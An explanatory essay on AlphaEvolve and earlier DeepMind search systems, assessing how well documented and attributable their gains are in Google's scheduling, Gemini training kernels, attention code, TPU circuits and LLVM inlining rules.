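# AI-discovered optimizations inside AI developers: what directly attributable gains show about AI's contribution to AI progress

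## What counts as an optimization attributable to an AI system?

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a code-writing AI system of the same name, reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The system also found a faster way to do one heavy calculation in Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

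Both figures describe attributable gains, meaning improvements that one can trace to a specific thing an AI system made. Most of the help that AI gives to AI developers is harder to pin down. A gain is attributable when four conditions hold:

1. There is an identifiable artifact, such as a function, a circuit or a table of settings, that engineers can take out and put back.
2. There is a known baseline, the earlier solution to the same task.
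3. Someone has measured the difference between the two on the same quantity, for instance running time or idle machines.
4. A record shows that the AI system produced the artifact.

Two hypothetical cases show why the conditions matter. In the first, an AI system writes a new rule for deciding which machine in a data center gets the next job. Because the old rule still exists, engineers can run both on the same day's jobs and compare how much capacity each leaves idle. If a colleague doubts the result, they can switch the old rule back on for a week. In the second, an engineer at the same company spends a year asking a chatbot about error messages and believes that she finds bugs a third faster than before. She may well be right, but the chatbot's suggestions are spread across hundreds of small fixes, many of which she rewrote, and there is no version of that year without the chatbot to compare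 against. This kind of help is diffuse assistance. It could easily be worth more to the company than the scheduling rule, but the company would have no good way to find out.

### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and can then write text and code. It learns during a training run, in which thousands of AI chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. AI chips are processors suited to the arithmetic these models use, mainly matrix multiplication, which is the multiplying of large grids of numbers. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), made by Nvidia and others, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A kernel is a small program that performs one computationally heavy operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip.

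A kernel runs many times during training, so even a small saving adds up. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives this as the reason its engineering targets were worth the effort.

AlphaEvolve finds its improvements by evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system's use in mathematics, describes how this works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, a program that the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new version. The system uses high-scoring versions as starting points for the next round.

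The evaluator makes gains from this kind of search easy to attribute. It rejects code that fails, so a language model that is often wrong can still be useful. It also gives every candidate a numerical score and can score the baseline the same way. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that, because the system depends on the evaluator, it can't handle tasks that require experiments by hand.

It is easy to establish who wrote the code, because the system stores the programs it generates along with their scores. Credit for the result is harder to assign, since people write the evaluator, the starting program and the problem statement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering the constraints and scoring that would steer the system toward valid solutions.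 An attributable gain is therefore one where an AI system wrote the artifact, usually after people had defined the problem precisely.

The baseline is easy to confuse with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had used the AI system. The old scheduling rule is a baseline, but without the AI system, Google might have kept using that rule or its engineers might have written a better one in the meantime. A measurement against the baseline doesn't show which would have happened.

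### Three strengths of evidence

The weakest evidence of a gain is a benchmark score, which shows that the artifact beats the baseline on a fixed set of test cases, in isolation from the system around it. An accurate score can still be a poor measure of the gain to the whole system, because the artifact may account for a small share of the total work. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

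A result in simulation is stronger. The artifact runs inside a model of the real system, such as a replay of jobs that a data center handled last month, so its effects on the rest of the system show up too. The result is only as good as the simulator. The search may also have merely fitted the quirks of the cases the evaluator used for scoring. A held-out test, on cases that played no part in the search, guards against that, but not against a simulator that leaves out something important.

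Measurement after deployment is the strongest of the three because it tests the artifact on the real workload, including anything the simulator's designers forgot. Its weakness is that other changes to the production system can affect the same metric. The 0.7% figure is well supported largely because the scheduling rule went through a simulator and a held-out test before Google measured its effect across its machines.

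Deployment doesn't show that anyone measured an artifact's effect in production, because a company can deploy it based on a benchmark result alone.

### Precursors: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch

DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, had built three earlier systems that searched for better algorithms.

AlphaTensor searched over ways to multiply matrices. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method published by the mathematician Volker Strassen in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Every such method corresponds to a way of breaking up a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the task, into simple pieces that each require one multiplication. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a one-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Each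 move subtracts a piece and loses the player a point, and the player wins by reaching a tensor of zeros, which guarantees that the method is correct. A neural network learned the game by playing it. According to Google DeepMind (2022), training began without any existing methods, and the network rediscovered Strassen's.

AlphaTensor reduced the 4×4 case to 47 multiplications, but only in an arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1, which is not useful for training ordinary AI models. In standard arithmetic it improved other sizes, for example from 80 multiplications to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one. Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded the system for measured speed on a GPU and a TPU, and it found methods faster than Strassen's on both, although a method tuned to one chip did less well on the other. These are all benchmark results, and according to an article in Communications of the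 ACM, a computing magazine, they were "more theoretical than practical at this point".

AlphaDev took the same approach to sorting. It searched over sequences of assembly instructions, the elementary commands of a processor, adding one instruction per move and earning reward for sorting test inputs correctly and fast. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) reports a routine for three elements with 17 instructions, where the best human version had 18, and one for five elements with 42 instead of 46. The team translated its routines for three, four and five elements into C++, and the LLVM project accepted them into its standard C++ library. Several million people use this library, and nobody had changed its versions of these routines in over a decade.

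This is in most respects a clear example of an attributable gain. The new routines were up to 70% faster on sequences of five elements and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000. But those figures come from benchmarks run before the code went into wide use, and the estimate that the routines run trillions of times a day counts calls and doesn't measure time saved.

Some of the 70% speedup probably came from replacing a library routine that had fallen behind what people already knew how to do. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speedup partly to a new trick that saves an instruction and partly to code without branches (if–else jumps). But the human-designed sorting networks they used as a benchmark already ran without branches.

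In the same paper, the team also tried an older technique, which makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps the ones that help. It failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing. But when it started from a near-optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length routines for three, four and five elements, the kind that went into the library, and used less computation. AlphaDev still did better on more complicated routines with branches. So an AI system did produce a real improvement, but a method that needs less computation might have produced much the same one if someone had applied it to the problem.

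FunSearch, later in 2023, was the first of the three to use a language model. It searched over short Python programs. People wrote the evaluator and a skeleton of the solution, and the model wrote and rewrote the one function that controlled the important choices. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger set than any previously known, although only four of 140 runs found one that large. On a related question, the researchers read a program that FunSearch had written, noticed a symmetry in it, and narrowed the search accordingly. This led to a better result, which is attributable to both the researchers and FunSearch.

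The same paper has a result much more relevant to data centers. In online bin packing, a rule assigns each item to a bin as it arrives, and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. Assigning jobs to machines is a problem of this type. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. FunSearch evolved a rule that does this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise chooses a bin that will have more room left. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. The difference is very large, but the data were artificial and the baselines came from textbooks, so the result gives little idea of what a company with a carefully tuned scheduler would gain.

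### What language models added

Evolutionary search over programs is decades older than language models. Traditionally, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain, people had to write the rules for altering a program by hand, and good rules for one problem were of little use for the next. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev replaced those rules with neural networks that learned to choose moves, but each needed a purpose-built game and its own training process. A language model has already learned from human code what plausible changes look like, so the user can move to a new problem by writing a new evaluator and starting program, without changing the model. The output is also ordinary code that engineers can read, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to approve it for a production system.

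The model's contribution to FunSearch was still modest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. They drew on the order of a million samples from it and found that the exact choice of model made little difference. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and works better as the underlying language model improves. It also allows evaluations that run for hours on AI chips, whereas FunSearch needed each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve can therefore time a kernel on the chip that will train the next model. Better language models also improve the search for cheaper ways to train them, which is the main reason gains of around 1% have attracted interest well beyond Google.

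AI developers want to know how much AI speeds up their own research. Outside evaluators do too, partly because some developers have tied safety thresholds to the answer. This quantity is AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI research and development compared with not using it. Measuring it directly would require two otherwise identical laboratories, one with AI and one without, and nobody has those. A single optimization, such as a scheduling rule or a kernel, is much smaller in scope, but it can be tested against the version it replaced, so cause and effect are easiest to see in these cases.

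## How did AlphaEvolve improve Google's data centers and Gemini's training?

Google DeepMind has described four uses of AlphaEvolve on the company's own computing systems: the scheduling rule, the faster kernel for Gemini, faster code for attention (a central operation in language models), and a simpler circuit for a future TPU. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the white paper that Novikov and colleagues published in May 2025, which covers the four cases in about four pages. The paper explains fairly clearly how the searches worked but gives much less detail about how Google measured the results.

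### How the search works

An engineer starts with a program that performs the task, even if badly, and uses special comments to mark the only parts AlphaEvolve may change. She also writes the evaluator, usually a Python function that returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve runs many rounds of the search at once. In each round, it draws one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a set of instructions. The engineer can also add background material, such as equations or research papers.

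The language model usually replies with edits instead of a complete program. Each edit quotes some of the existing code and gives its replacement. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version, which got 79.6% of images right, the current one, which gets 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The model proposes adding layers, on the grounds that the network is too small, and using a different training algorithm.

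AlphaEvolve uses two models to generate ideas. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the system can try many ideas per hour, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better one. The system can also evolve the instructions given to the models, using a model to suggest wording and a second database to store the versions.

Fully evaluating a single program can take around 100 hours of computing time, so the engineer can set up a series of increasingly hard tests, and AlphaEvolve drops a candidate as soon as it does badly on one of them. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends that customers give a program that fails a basic check a score of −10,000 or worse, so that the search ignores it. A language model can grade candidates on goals that are hard to express in a scoring function, such as the simplicity of the code.

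The database has to keep good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one. Novikov and colleagues say they took ideas from two older methods. One, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, so a short program can survive even when a longer one outscores it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the traits that define the categories. The other method divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, which keeps one early success from taking over the whole search. This variety matters because a good solution may need many steps. For instance, the program that found AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying 4×4 matrices was the product of 15 successive changes.

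Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the loop matter by removing them one at a time on two mathematical tasks, and the results got worse each time. They also got worse when the language model received only the starting program in every round, so that no change could build on an earlier one. The team published no such comparison for the four engineering cases, so nobody outside Google can say how much better the evolutionary search did on the scheduling rule or the kernel than asking Gemini for a better version several thousand times would have done.

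Other groups have built their own versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source version, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. So the method doesn't depend on anything secret. But nobody outside Google can rerun the four results there, because the evaluators relied on Google's workload records, internal code and chip designs.

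### Scheduling jobs in the data centers

Borg is the system that decides which machine runs each job in Google's data centers. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015), it first finds the machines that have enough free resources and meet the job's other requirements. Then it scores those machines and picks one with a high score.

A poor choice at the scoring stage can strand resources. Suppose a machine has 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and Borg gives it two jobs that each need 4 cores and 32 GB. The jobs use all the memory but only half the cores. Every job needs some memory, so no other job can use the eight stranded cores until one of these two ends. If Borg had paired one of the jobs with another that needed 12 cores and 32 GB, the two would have filled the machine exactly.

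#### The old rule and the new one

AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule Google was then using. Novikov and colleagues don't publish that rule, but it was probably good, because Google's engineers had been working on this problem for at least a decade. Borg's original scoring spread jobs across all machines, which left room for sudden peaks in load but made it hard to place large jobs. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid of this and the best-fit rule, designed to reduce stranding, which Verma and colleagues report packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Google's rule was therefore a much tougher baseline than the textbook rules that FunSearch beat on artificial data.

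The new rule is short enough to print. Let *c* be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a machine with a higher (less negative) score is a better choice. The last two terms measure how badly the job's shape matches the free space. Together they are never less than 2, and they equal 2 only when *c* = *m*, which means that the job would take the same fraction of the free processors as of the free memory. In that case the free processors and memory shrink in proportion, and neither runs out early. The first two terms are smaller when the machine has more room.

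The table shows how this works for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, with invented numbers for three machines.

| Machine | Free before | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 | 12 cores, 4 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

The evolved rule rightly ranks machine B last, because the job would leave it with 12 cores and almost no memory. More surprisingly, it ranks C above A. Both match the job's shape perfectly, but best fit would choose A because it has less free capacity.

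A rule that spreads jobs over roomier machines could have a drawback, because it might leave fewer machines completely empty. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper on placing virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent), explains that Google wants some machines empty because large jobs need them and because engineers can update them without disturbing anyone. Borg weighs other objectives alongside the packing score, so the effect may be small, but Novikov and colleagues report only the recovered capacity.

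#### From the simulator to the data centers

During the search, a simulator of Google's data centers evaluated each candidate rule on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found suitable, so a bad rule could have wasted capacity but couldn't have put a job on a machine that was too small. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the rule Google was already using, and Google deployed it on all its machines.

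Novikov and colleagues don't say how large the gain was in the simulator or how closely the simulator resembles the real Borg. Other Google papers suggest that the resemblance could be very close. Verma and colleagues describe a simulator that contains a complete copy of the code for Borg's central controller, and Ling and colleagues built one that also runs the production scheduling code.

Google had an alternative based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which machine to choose. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also say that it was easier to understand, debug and deploy, which is plausible because the rule is a formula with only four terms. Unlike with a neural network, an engineer can use a calculator to work out why a job ended up on an unexpected machine.

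The rule came from an early version of AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues said in the May 2025 announcement that the rule had been in production for over a year, and Google first released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. A language model older and weaker than Gemini 2.0 therefore presumably wrote the rule, which is the best-documented of the four gains.

#### How Google arrived at 0.7%

Novikov and colleagues report that Google's measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and that the 0.7% consists of resources that would otherwise be stranded. This is the only one of the four cases where they clearly describe a measurement after deployment, so it has the strongest kind of evidence.

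They don't describe how they measured this, however, and such measurements are hard to do well. In *LAVA*, Ling and colleagues point out that the jobs and the number of machines in a data center keep changing, so it is difficult to trace a change in any metric to one modification. For some tests, they divided the machines in a pool into two halves and used the new scheduling method on only one. That doesn't work for stranding, which Google can measure accurately only for a whole pool, so they used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the change and compared the prediction with the actual result.

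In one pool, their method reduced stranded processor capacity by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 5.5%. That interval is far too wide to detect an effect of 0.7%, but Google could have measured such an effect by averaging over many pools. If the errors in different pools were independent, averaging over 100 pools would narrow the uncertainty from about ±2.5 percentage points to about ±0.25. The 0.7% figure is therefore plausible as a measurement, but it required a lot of data and a careful comparison. Novikov and colleagues publish neither its margin of error nor the period it covers.

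It is also not entirely clear what "recovers" means. Ling and colleagues write that to measure stranding, Google regularly takes the current state of the machines and simulates adding typical virtual machines until no more fit. Whatever capacity is left over counts as stranded. If Google measured the effect of AlphaEvolve's rule the same way, the 0.7% is capacity that new jobs could use when the data center fills up, but not necessarily capacity that jobs were using on an average day.

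The rule's formula covers only CPUs and memory, with no term for AI chips. Novikov and colleagues describe the result as a share of Google's "fleet-wide compute resources", which a reader could easily take to include the TPUs that train Gemini, but they don't report how many hours of TPU time, if any, the rule freed.

The average may also hide cases where the new rule does worse than the old one. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for deciding which requests to admit to a GPU, and tested them on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the search optimized the average improvement, the rules beat first-come, first-served by about 30% on average but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. In the worst 5% of cases, the average loss was 9.2%. Most of the losses came on short streams, where the rules turned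 away small requests to save room for better ones that never arrived. When the search optimized the worst 5% of outcomes instead, the losses almost disappeared, but the average gain fell to about 12%.

Google's scheduling problem is different, and a rule that increases capacity by less than 1% leaves less room for this kind of gamble. Still, Novikov and colleagues don't say how the evaluator combined results from different data centers, or whether any of them lost capacity. An average gain of 0.7% could come from a small improvement everywhere, or from large improvements in some data centers that outweigh losses in others.

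### Dividing up matrix multiplications for Gemini

The matrices in a large language model are too big for the fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units, so a kernel cuts them into rectangular blocks, called tiles, and multiplies them tile by tile. Tile size doesn't change the mathematical result, but it can greatly affect how long the multiplication takes.

Larger tiles reduce the time spent moving data. When a simple kernel multiplies two square matrices with *n* rows each, using square tiles with *b* rows, it fetches each number from slow memory *n*/*b* times. With *n* = 4,096, that means 32 fetches per number for tiles of 128 rows and 16 for tiles of 256 rows. But large tiles may not fit in fast memory, and they can waste more work on padding when they don't divide the matrix evenly. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs five tiles of 256 rows, which cover 1,280 rows, so 14% of the work is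 spent on padding. With tiles of 128 rows, only about 5% is.

The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and, as Novikov and colleagues explain, on the chip, the compiler and the kernel's other operations. Engineers usually choose it in one of two ways. They can run an automatic search, but they have to repeat it whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research. Or an expert can write a rule that picks a tile size for any shape, which takes deep knowledge of the hardware and a lot of time. Google had an expert-written rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training, and this was AlphaEvolve's baseline.

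AlphaEvolve wrote new versions of the rule, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the tile sizes each version set. As with Borg, a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong, because it only changed how the kernel divided up the multiplication. The team collected the shapes automatically from kernel users. It used half of them in the search and the other half to test whether the finished rule worked on new shapes.

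The 23% speedup is the average gain over the expert-written rule, and Novikov and colleagues call the 1% cut in training time "corresponding". Together, the two numbers give a rough estimate of the kernel's share of training time. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, each multiplication takes 81% of its former time, a saving of 19%. For this to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total. Since the 1% is rounded, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. This is believable for one kernel among many, so the two claims are at least consistent.

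It is less clear how Google got the 1%. The word "corresponding" suggests that Google may have calculated it from the kernel's share of training time, the reverse of the estimate above. Google could also have measured it by timing a few hundred training steps with each rule, which would take little compute and be quite convincing. Novikov and colleagues don't say which method Google used or which Gemini model the figure refers to.

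Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the 23% average gain was measured on the unseen shapes, the shapes used in the search, or both. They also don't say whether common shapes counted for more than rare ones. If every shape counted equally, the gain in real training could be larger or smaller than 23%, because a few shapes may account for most of the running time.

The published evidence for the kernel is a benchmark, though a good one. It used real chips and realistic shapes, and set aside part of the data for testing. Google has also put the kernel rule into production, which shows that its engineers trusted the result. But Google hasn't described how it obtained the 1% figure, so the evidence is weaker than for the scheduling rule.

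#### Time saved for engineers

Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that the search also cut the engineering time needed to optimize the kernel from several months to days. In their announcement, published the same month, they give the starting point as "weeks of expert effort". The two estimates could differ by a factor of five or more, and they don't explain how they arrived at either one.

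Both also compare weeks or months of people's work with days of automated experiments, leaving out the time people spent writing the evaluator, collecting the shapes and checking the result. But once the evaluator exists, engineers can rerun the search for the next chip or kernel version with little extra work. For a company that regularly designs new TPUs, the saving in engineering time might matter more than the 1%.

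Gemini wrote the rule that made Gemini's training faster, but Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that an improvement takes months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### Speeding up attention

Attention is the operation a language model uses to compute how relevant each word in a text is to every other word. Most models perform it with FlashAttention, which processes the text in blocks to avoid writing a large table of intermediate results to slow memory. At Google, a compiler called XLA translates the FlashAttention code in several stages into instructions for a particular chip.

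AlphaEvolve worked on the code that the compiler produces between these stages. Engineers normally read this code only when looking for a bug, and the compiler has already optimized it heavily. Google chose the code for an important model that was already answering requests on GPUs. Unlike the tiling rule, this work was therefore aimed at reducing the cost of running a model and had no direct effect on training.

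The baseline was the compiler's output, and the goal was to reduce the running time of the whole block of code, including the steps that prepare the data for attention and process the results. Because AlphaEvolve was rewriting the calculation itself, a candidate could easily be fast but wrong, so the evaluator ran each version on random inputs and compared its results with the original code's. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts also checked that the final version was correct for every possible input.

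Novikov and colleagues report that attention itself became 32% faster, while the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Their announcement gives the first number as "up to a 32.5% speedup". That wording is odd because "up to" normally refers to the best of several results, and the white paper describes a single setup. The two figures may just be the same result rounded differently. Novikov and colleagues don't report the speedup for the whole block, which the search was trying to improve, but it must be between 15% and 32%, depending on how the running time was divided between the two parts.

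This is a benchmark result, and a narrower one than the kernel's. The team optimized one setup of one model on one type of hardware and tested it on the same setup. Google didn't need a held-out test if it only wanted to run that exact setup, but the result is weak evidence of how the same edits would perform on a longer text or a different GPU.

It is also unclear whether Google ever used the new attention code. Novikov and colleagues say that the scheduling and tiling rules are in production, but about attention they say only that such improvements could be built into compilers. Putting them to use might take time because a compiler regenerates its output whenever engineers change the original program, so edits to that output are lost unless someone adds them to the compiler or reapplies them each time. A 32% speedup in compiler output is therefore harder to use than a 23% speedup from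 a rule that engineers can paste into the original program.

### Simplifying a circuit in a TPU

The last case concerns the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Chip designers describe a circuit in a language called Verilog, and software called synthesis tools turns the description into a network of logic gates. Before that step, engineers often spend months rewriting the Verilog by hand to make the circuit smaller or use less power.

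Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit that its engineers had already heavily optimized, and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function. AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed some unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues don't say which bits or how many. A typical example would be a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and reserves 18 bits for the result. The largest possible product is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits, so two of the 18 bits are always zero and the designers can remove them.

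An error in a chip is much harder to fix than one in software, and Novikov and colleagues write that any proposal had to pass "robust verification methods". TPU designers confirmed that the changed circuit was correct, and the acknowledgements name four people who verified the results. But Novikov and colleagues don't say what the checks were. Engineers can prove mathematically that two circuits always give the same output, or simulate both on many inputs, which is weaker evidence. For a small circuit, a proof would be the normal choice.

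According to the white paper, the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to make the change earlier. Novikov and colleagues reasonably present this first experiment as evidence that the system can improve Verilog code and might shorten the design process in the future. However, in their announcement they don't mention that the synthesis tools found the same improvement, and say only that Google integrated the proposal into an upcoming TPU.

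Neither text gives a figure for the area or power saved, so the circuit doesn't meet one of the conditions for an attributable gain, a measured difference from the baseline. Without a published number to assess, the evidence doesn't reach even the level of a benchmark.

Google's later descriptions of this work are more enthusiastic. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a post introducing the system to business customers, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) write that it sped up the design of the company's next TPUs by finding "more efficient arithmetic circuits". They refer readers to the white paper for details, but it describes only one such circuit. In a post of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. This doesn't sound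 like the change in the white paper, which removed a few unnecessary bits, so Dean may be describing a later and more impressive result. But the post includes no measurements of the circuit or information on whether the synthesis tools would have found this one too.

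## Which other gains have AI developers traced to an AI system?

Google and Meta have both published more cases since AlphaEvolve's first four results. Google's account of AlphaEvolve's first year is mostly a list of figures, but two research papers, one on compiler rules at Google and one on kernels at Meta, describe their baselines well enough for an outsider to judge the gains.

### Google's report on AlphaEvolve's first year

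In the May 2026 post that quotes Jeff Dean on the TPU circuit, Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with three other improvements to Google's own systems: better rules for managing caches, a more efficient database, and smaller software. They call AlphaEvolve a core component of Google's infrastructure, but they describe each improvement in only a sentence or two and don't explain how Google measured it.

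A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer will probably need again soon. When it fills up, a replacement policy determines what to discard. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve found more efficient policies in two days, which had previously taken people months. Their claim is about engineers' time, and they don't say how much better the policies are, which cache they manage, or whether Google uses them.

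The database is Spanner, which many of Google's services rely on. Spanner writes new data to sorted files and later merges these files, a process called compaction. Every merge rewrites old data, so Spanner writes much more data than its users do. The ratio between the two amounts is called write amplification. If users write 1 terabyte in a day and Spanner writes 10, the write amplification is 10. The 20% cut that Novikov and colleagues report would lower it to 8.

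Merging less often is an easy way to reduce writing, but a read may then have to look through more files, so a new compaction rule that improves write amplification can slow reads. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for read speed and don't say whether the 20% comes from a simulation or from Spanner in production.

Neither of these changes has an obvious effect on AI training. Novikov and colleagues are even less specific about AI research itself. They write that AlphaEvolve is "rapidly advancing neural network building blocks" and contributing to safety measures for frontier models, but they don't name any change or its effect.

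The largest gains in training speed that they mention come from Google Cloud's customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, trained its models of molecules about four times as fast. Both gains are far larger than the 1% AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time. One likely reason is that Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's training code, while a payments company had less reason to. The Gemini figure also covers only one kernel, and Klarna may have let AlphaEvolve change much more of its program. The customers' results are therefore a poor guide to what AlphaEvolve could do for a leading AI developer.

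The remaining improvement is to compilers, which translate human-written code into processor instructions. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This is probably the 8.79% reported in a paper about a system named Magellan, since several of the paper's authors appear in the post's acknowledgements. If so, the paper gives the baseline that the post omits, and the gain looks much smaller.

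### Magellan: new rules for a compiler

A compiler has to make many choices whose best answers would take too long to compute. LLVM, the open-source project that adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines, makes these choices with rules that its engineers have refined over decades. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write replacements for these rules.

The main test was function inlining. A program normally stores a function once and calls it from several places. Inlining replaces a call with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function takes 10 instructions and each call to it takes 3. If the program calls it from five places, the function and its calls take 25 instructions, and inlining all five calls would raise the total to 50. But if the program calls it from only one place, inlining removes the call and the total falls from 13 to 10. The compiler can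 sometimes delete more code afterwards, such as a branch that can never run with the values that call supplies.

The search started from a rule that never inlined anything, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the changes. For each candidate rule, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled one of Google's internal search applications with it, and measured the size of the finished program. The compiler checks separately whether it may inline a call, so a bad rule could make the program larger but not incorrect.

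The team tried two versions of the search. In the first, the rule could use only 38 prepared facts about each call, such as how many other places call the same function. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. In the second, the language model had to work out which facts to get from LLVM. This search produced worse rules at first but reached 5.23% in the same time.

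Over 65% of the complete rules the model proposed in this freer version were invalid. The team then had the model write only the logic of each rule and used a conventional optimization program to choose the numbers. The share of invalid candidates fell to 13%, partly because each working piece of logic now produced many candidates, and the search passed 5% in about five hours. Rules found this way are only partly the language model's work, although the 5.23% result didn't depend on the optimization program.

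LLVM's rule mostly avoids inlining to save space, while the evolved rule aggressively inlines functions that have a single caller, like the one that shrank from 13 instructions to 10. It also favors inlining functions that only read data, because the compiler can often delete a lot of code afterward. The evolved rule is 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, but Chen and colleagues caution that it might not stay so short if it also had to handle speed, as LLVM's does.

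#### A stronger baseline

Google already had a neural network that makes the same decisions as LLVM's hand-written rule, and makes them better. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), the slides for an earlier talk on the project, lists Chrome on phones, the Fuchsia operating system and the Google Search app for Android among the products that use inlining for size in production.

The team compared the evolved rule with this network on more than ten production programs. The evolved rule made the programs 8.79% smaller on average and the network made them 8.52% smaller, both apparently relative to LLVM's hand-written rule. Switching a product from the network to the evolved rule would therefore make it about 0.3% smaller.

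Even this small difference may not show that the evolved rule is the better approach. The network was about two years old, and the team hadn't retrained it. Retraining it on current code might have closed the gap. But a rule that needs no retraining has an advantage. The evolved rule saved between 5.75% and 5.95% on each of four monthly versions of the search application, and did slightly better than the network overall.

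The evidence for these numbers is good. Most of the production programs presumably weren't used in the search, so the comparison works as a held-out test. File size is also unusually easy to measure, because a compiler with production settings should produce a file of the same size in a test as in a release. A size benchmark therefore comes close to a measurement after deployment. However, Chen and colleagues don't report how fast the smaller programs run. They call the evolved rule ready for production in their slides, but they don't report in the slides or the paper that Google has deployed it.

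As with Google's scheduling rule, the rule's main advantage over a neural network may be convenience. Engineers can ship it like any other part of the compiler, whereas a network needs special machinery to run inside one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which properties, if any, make this kind of search competitive with training a network.

#### Making programs faster

The team also tried to evolve an inlining rule that makes programs run faster, which was much harder. They tested it on clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++. The evaluator had to build clang with each candidate rule and then time it. This took longer than measuring a file, and the timings varied slightly between runs. The baseline was also strong, because the build used records of which parts of clang run most often and optimized code across file boundaries.

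Two searches started from a rule that never inlines, and neither beat LLVM's rule. The search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled after 60 rounds, with clang 2.4% slower than under LLVM's rule. After 100 rounds, or about a week, the search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro had only matched LLVM's rule. The team then started a Gemini 3 Pro search from the best rule found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it produced a rule that made clang 0.61% faster than under LLVM's rule.

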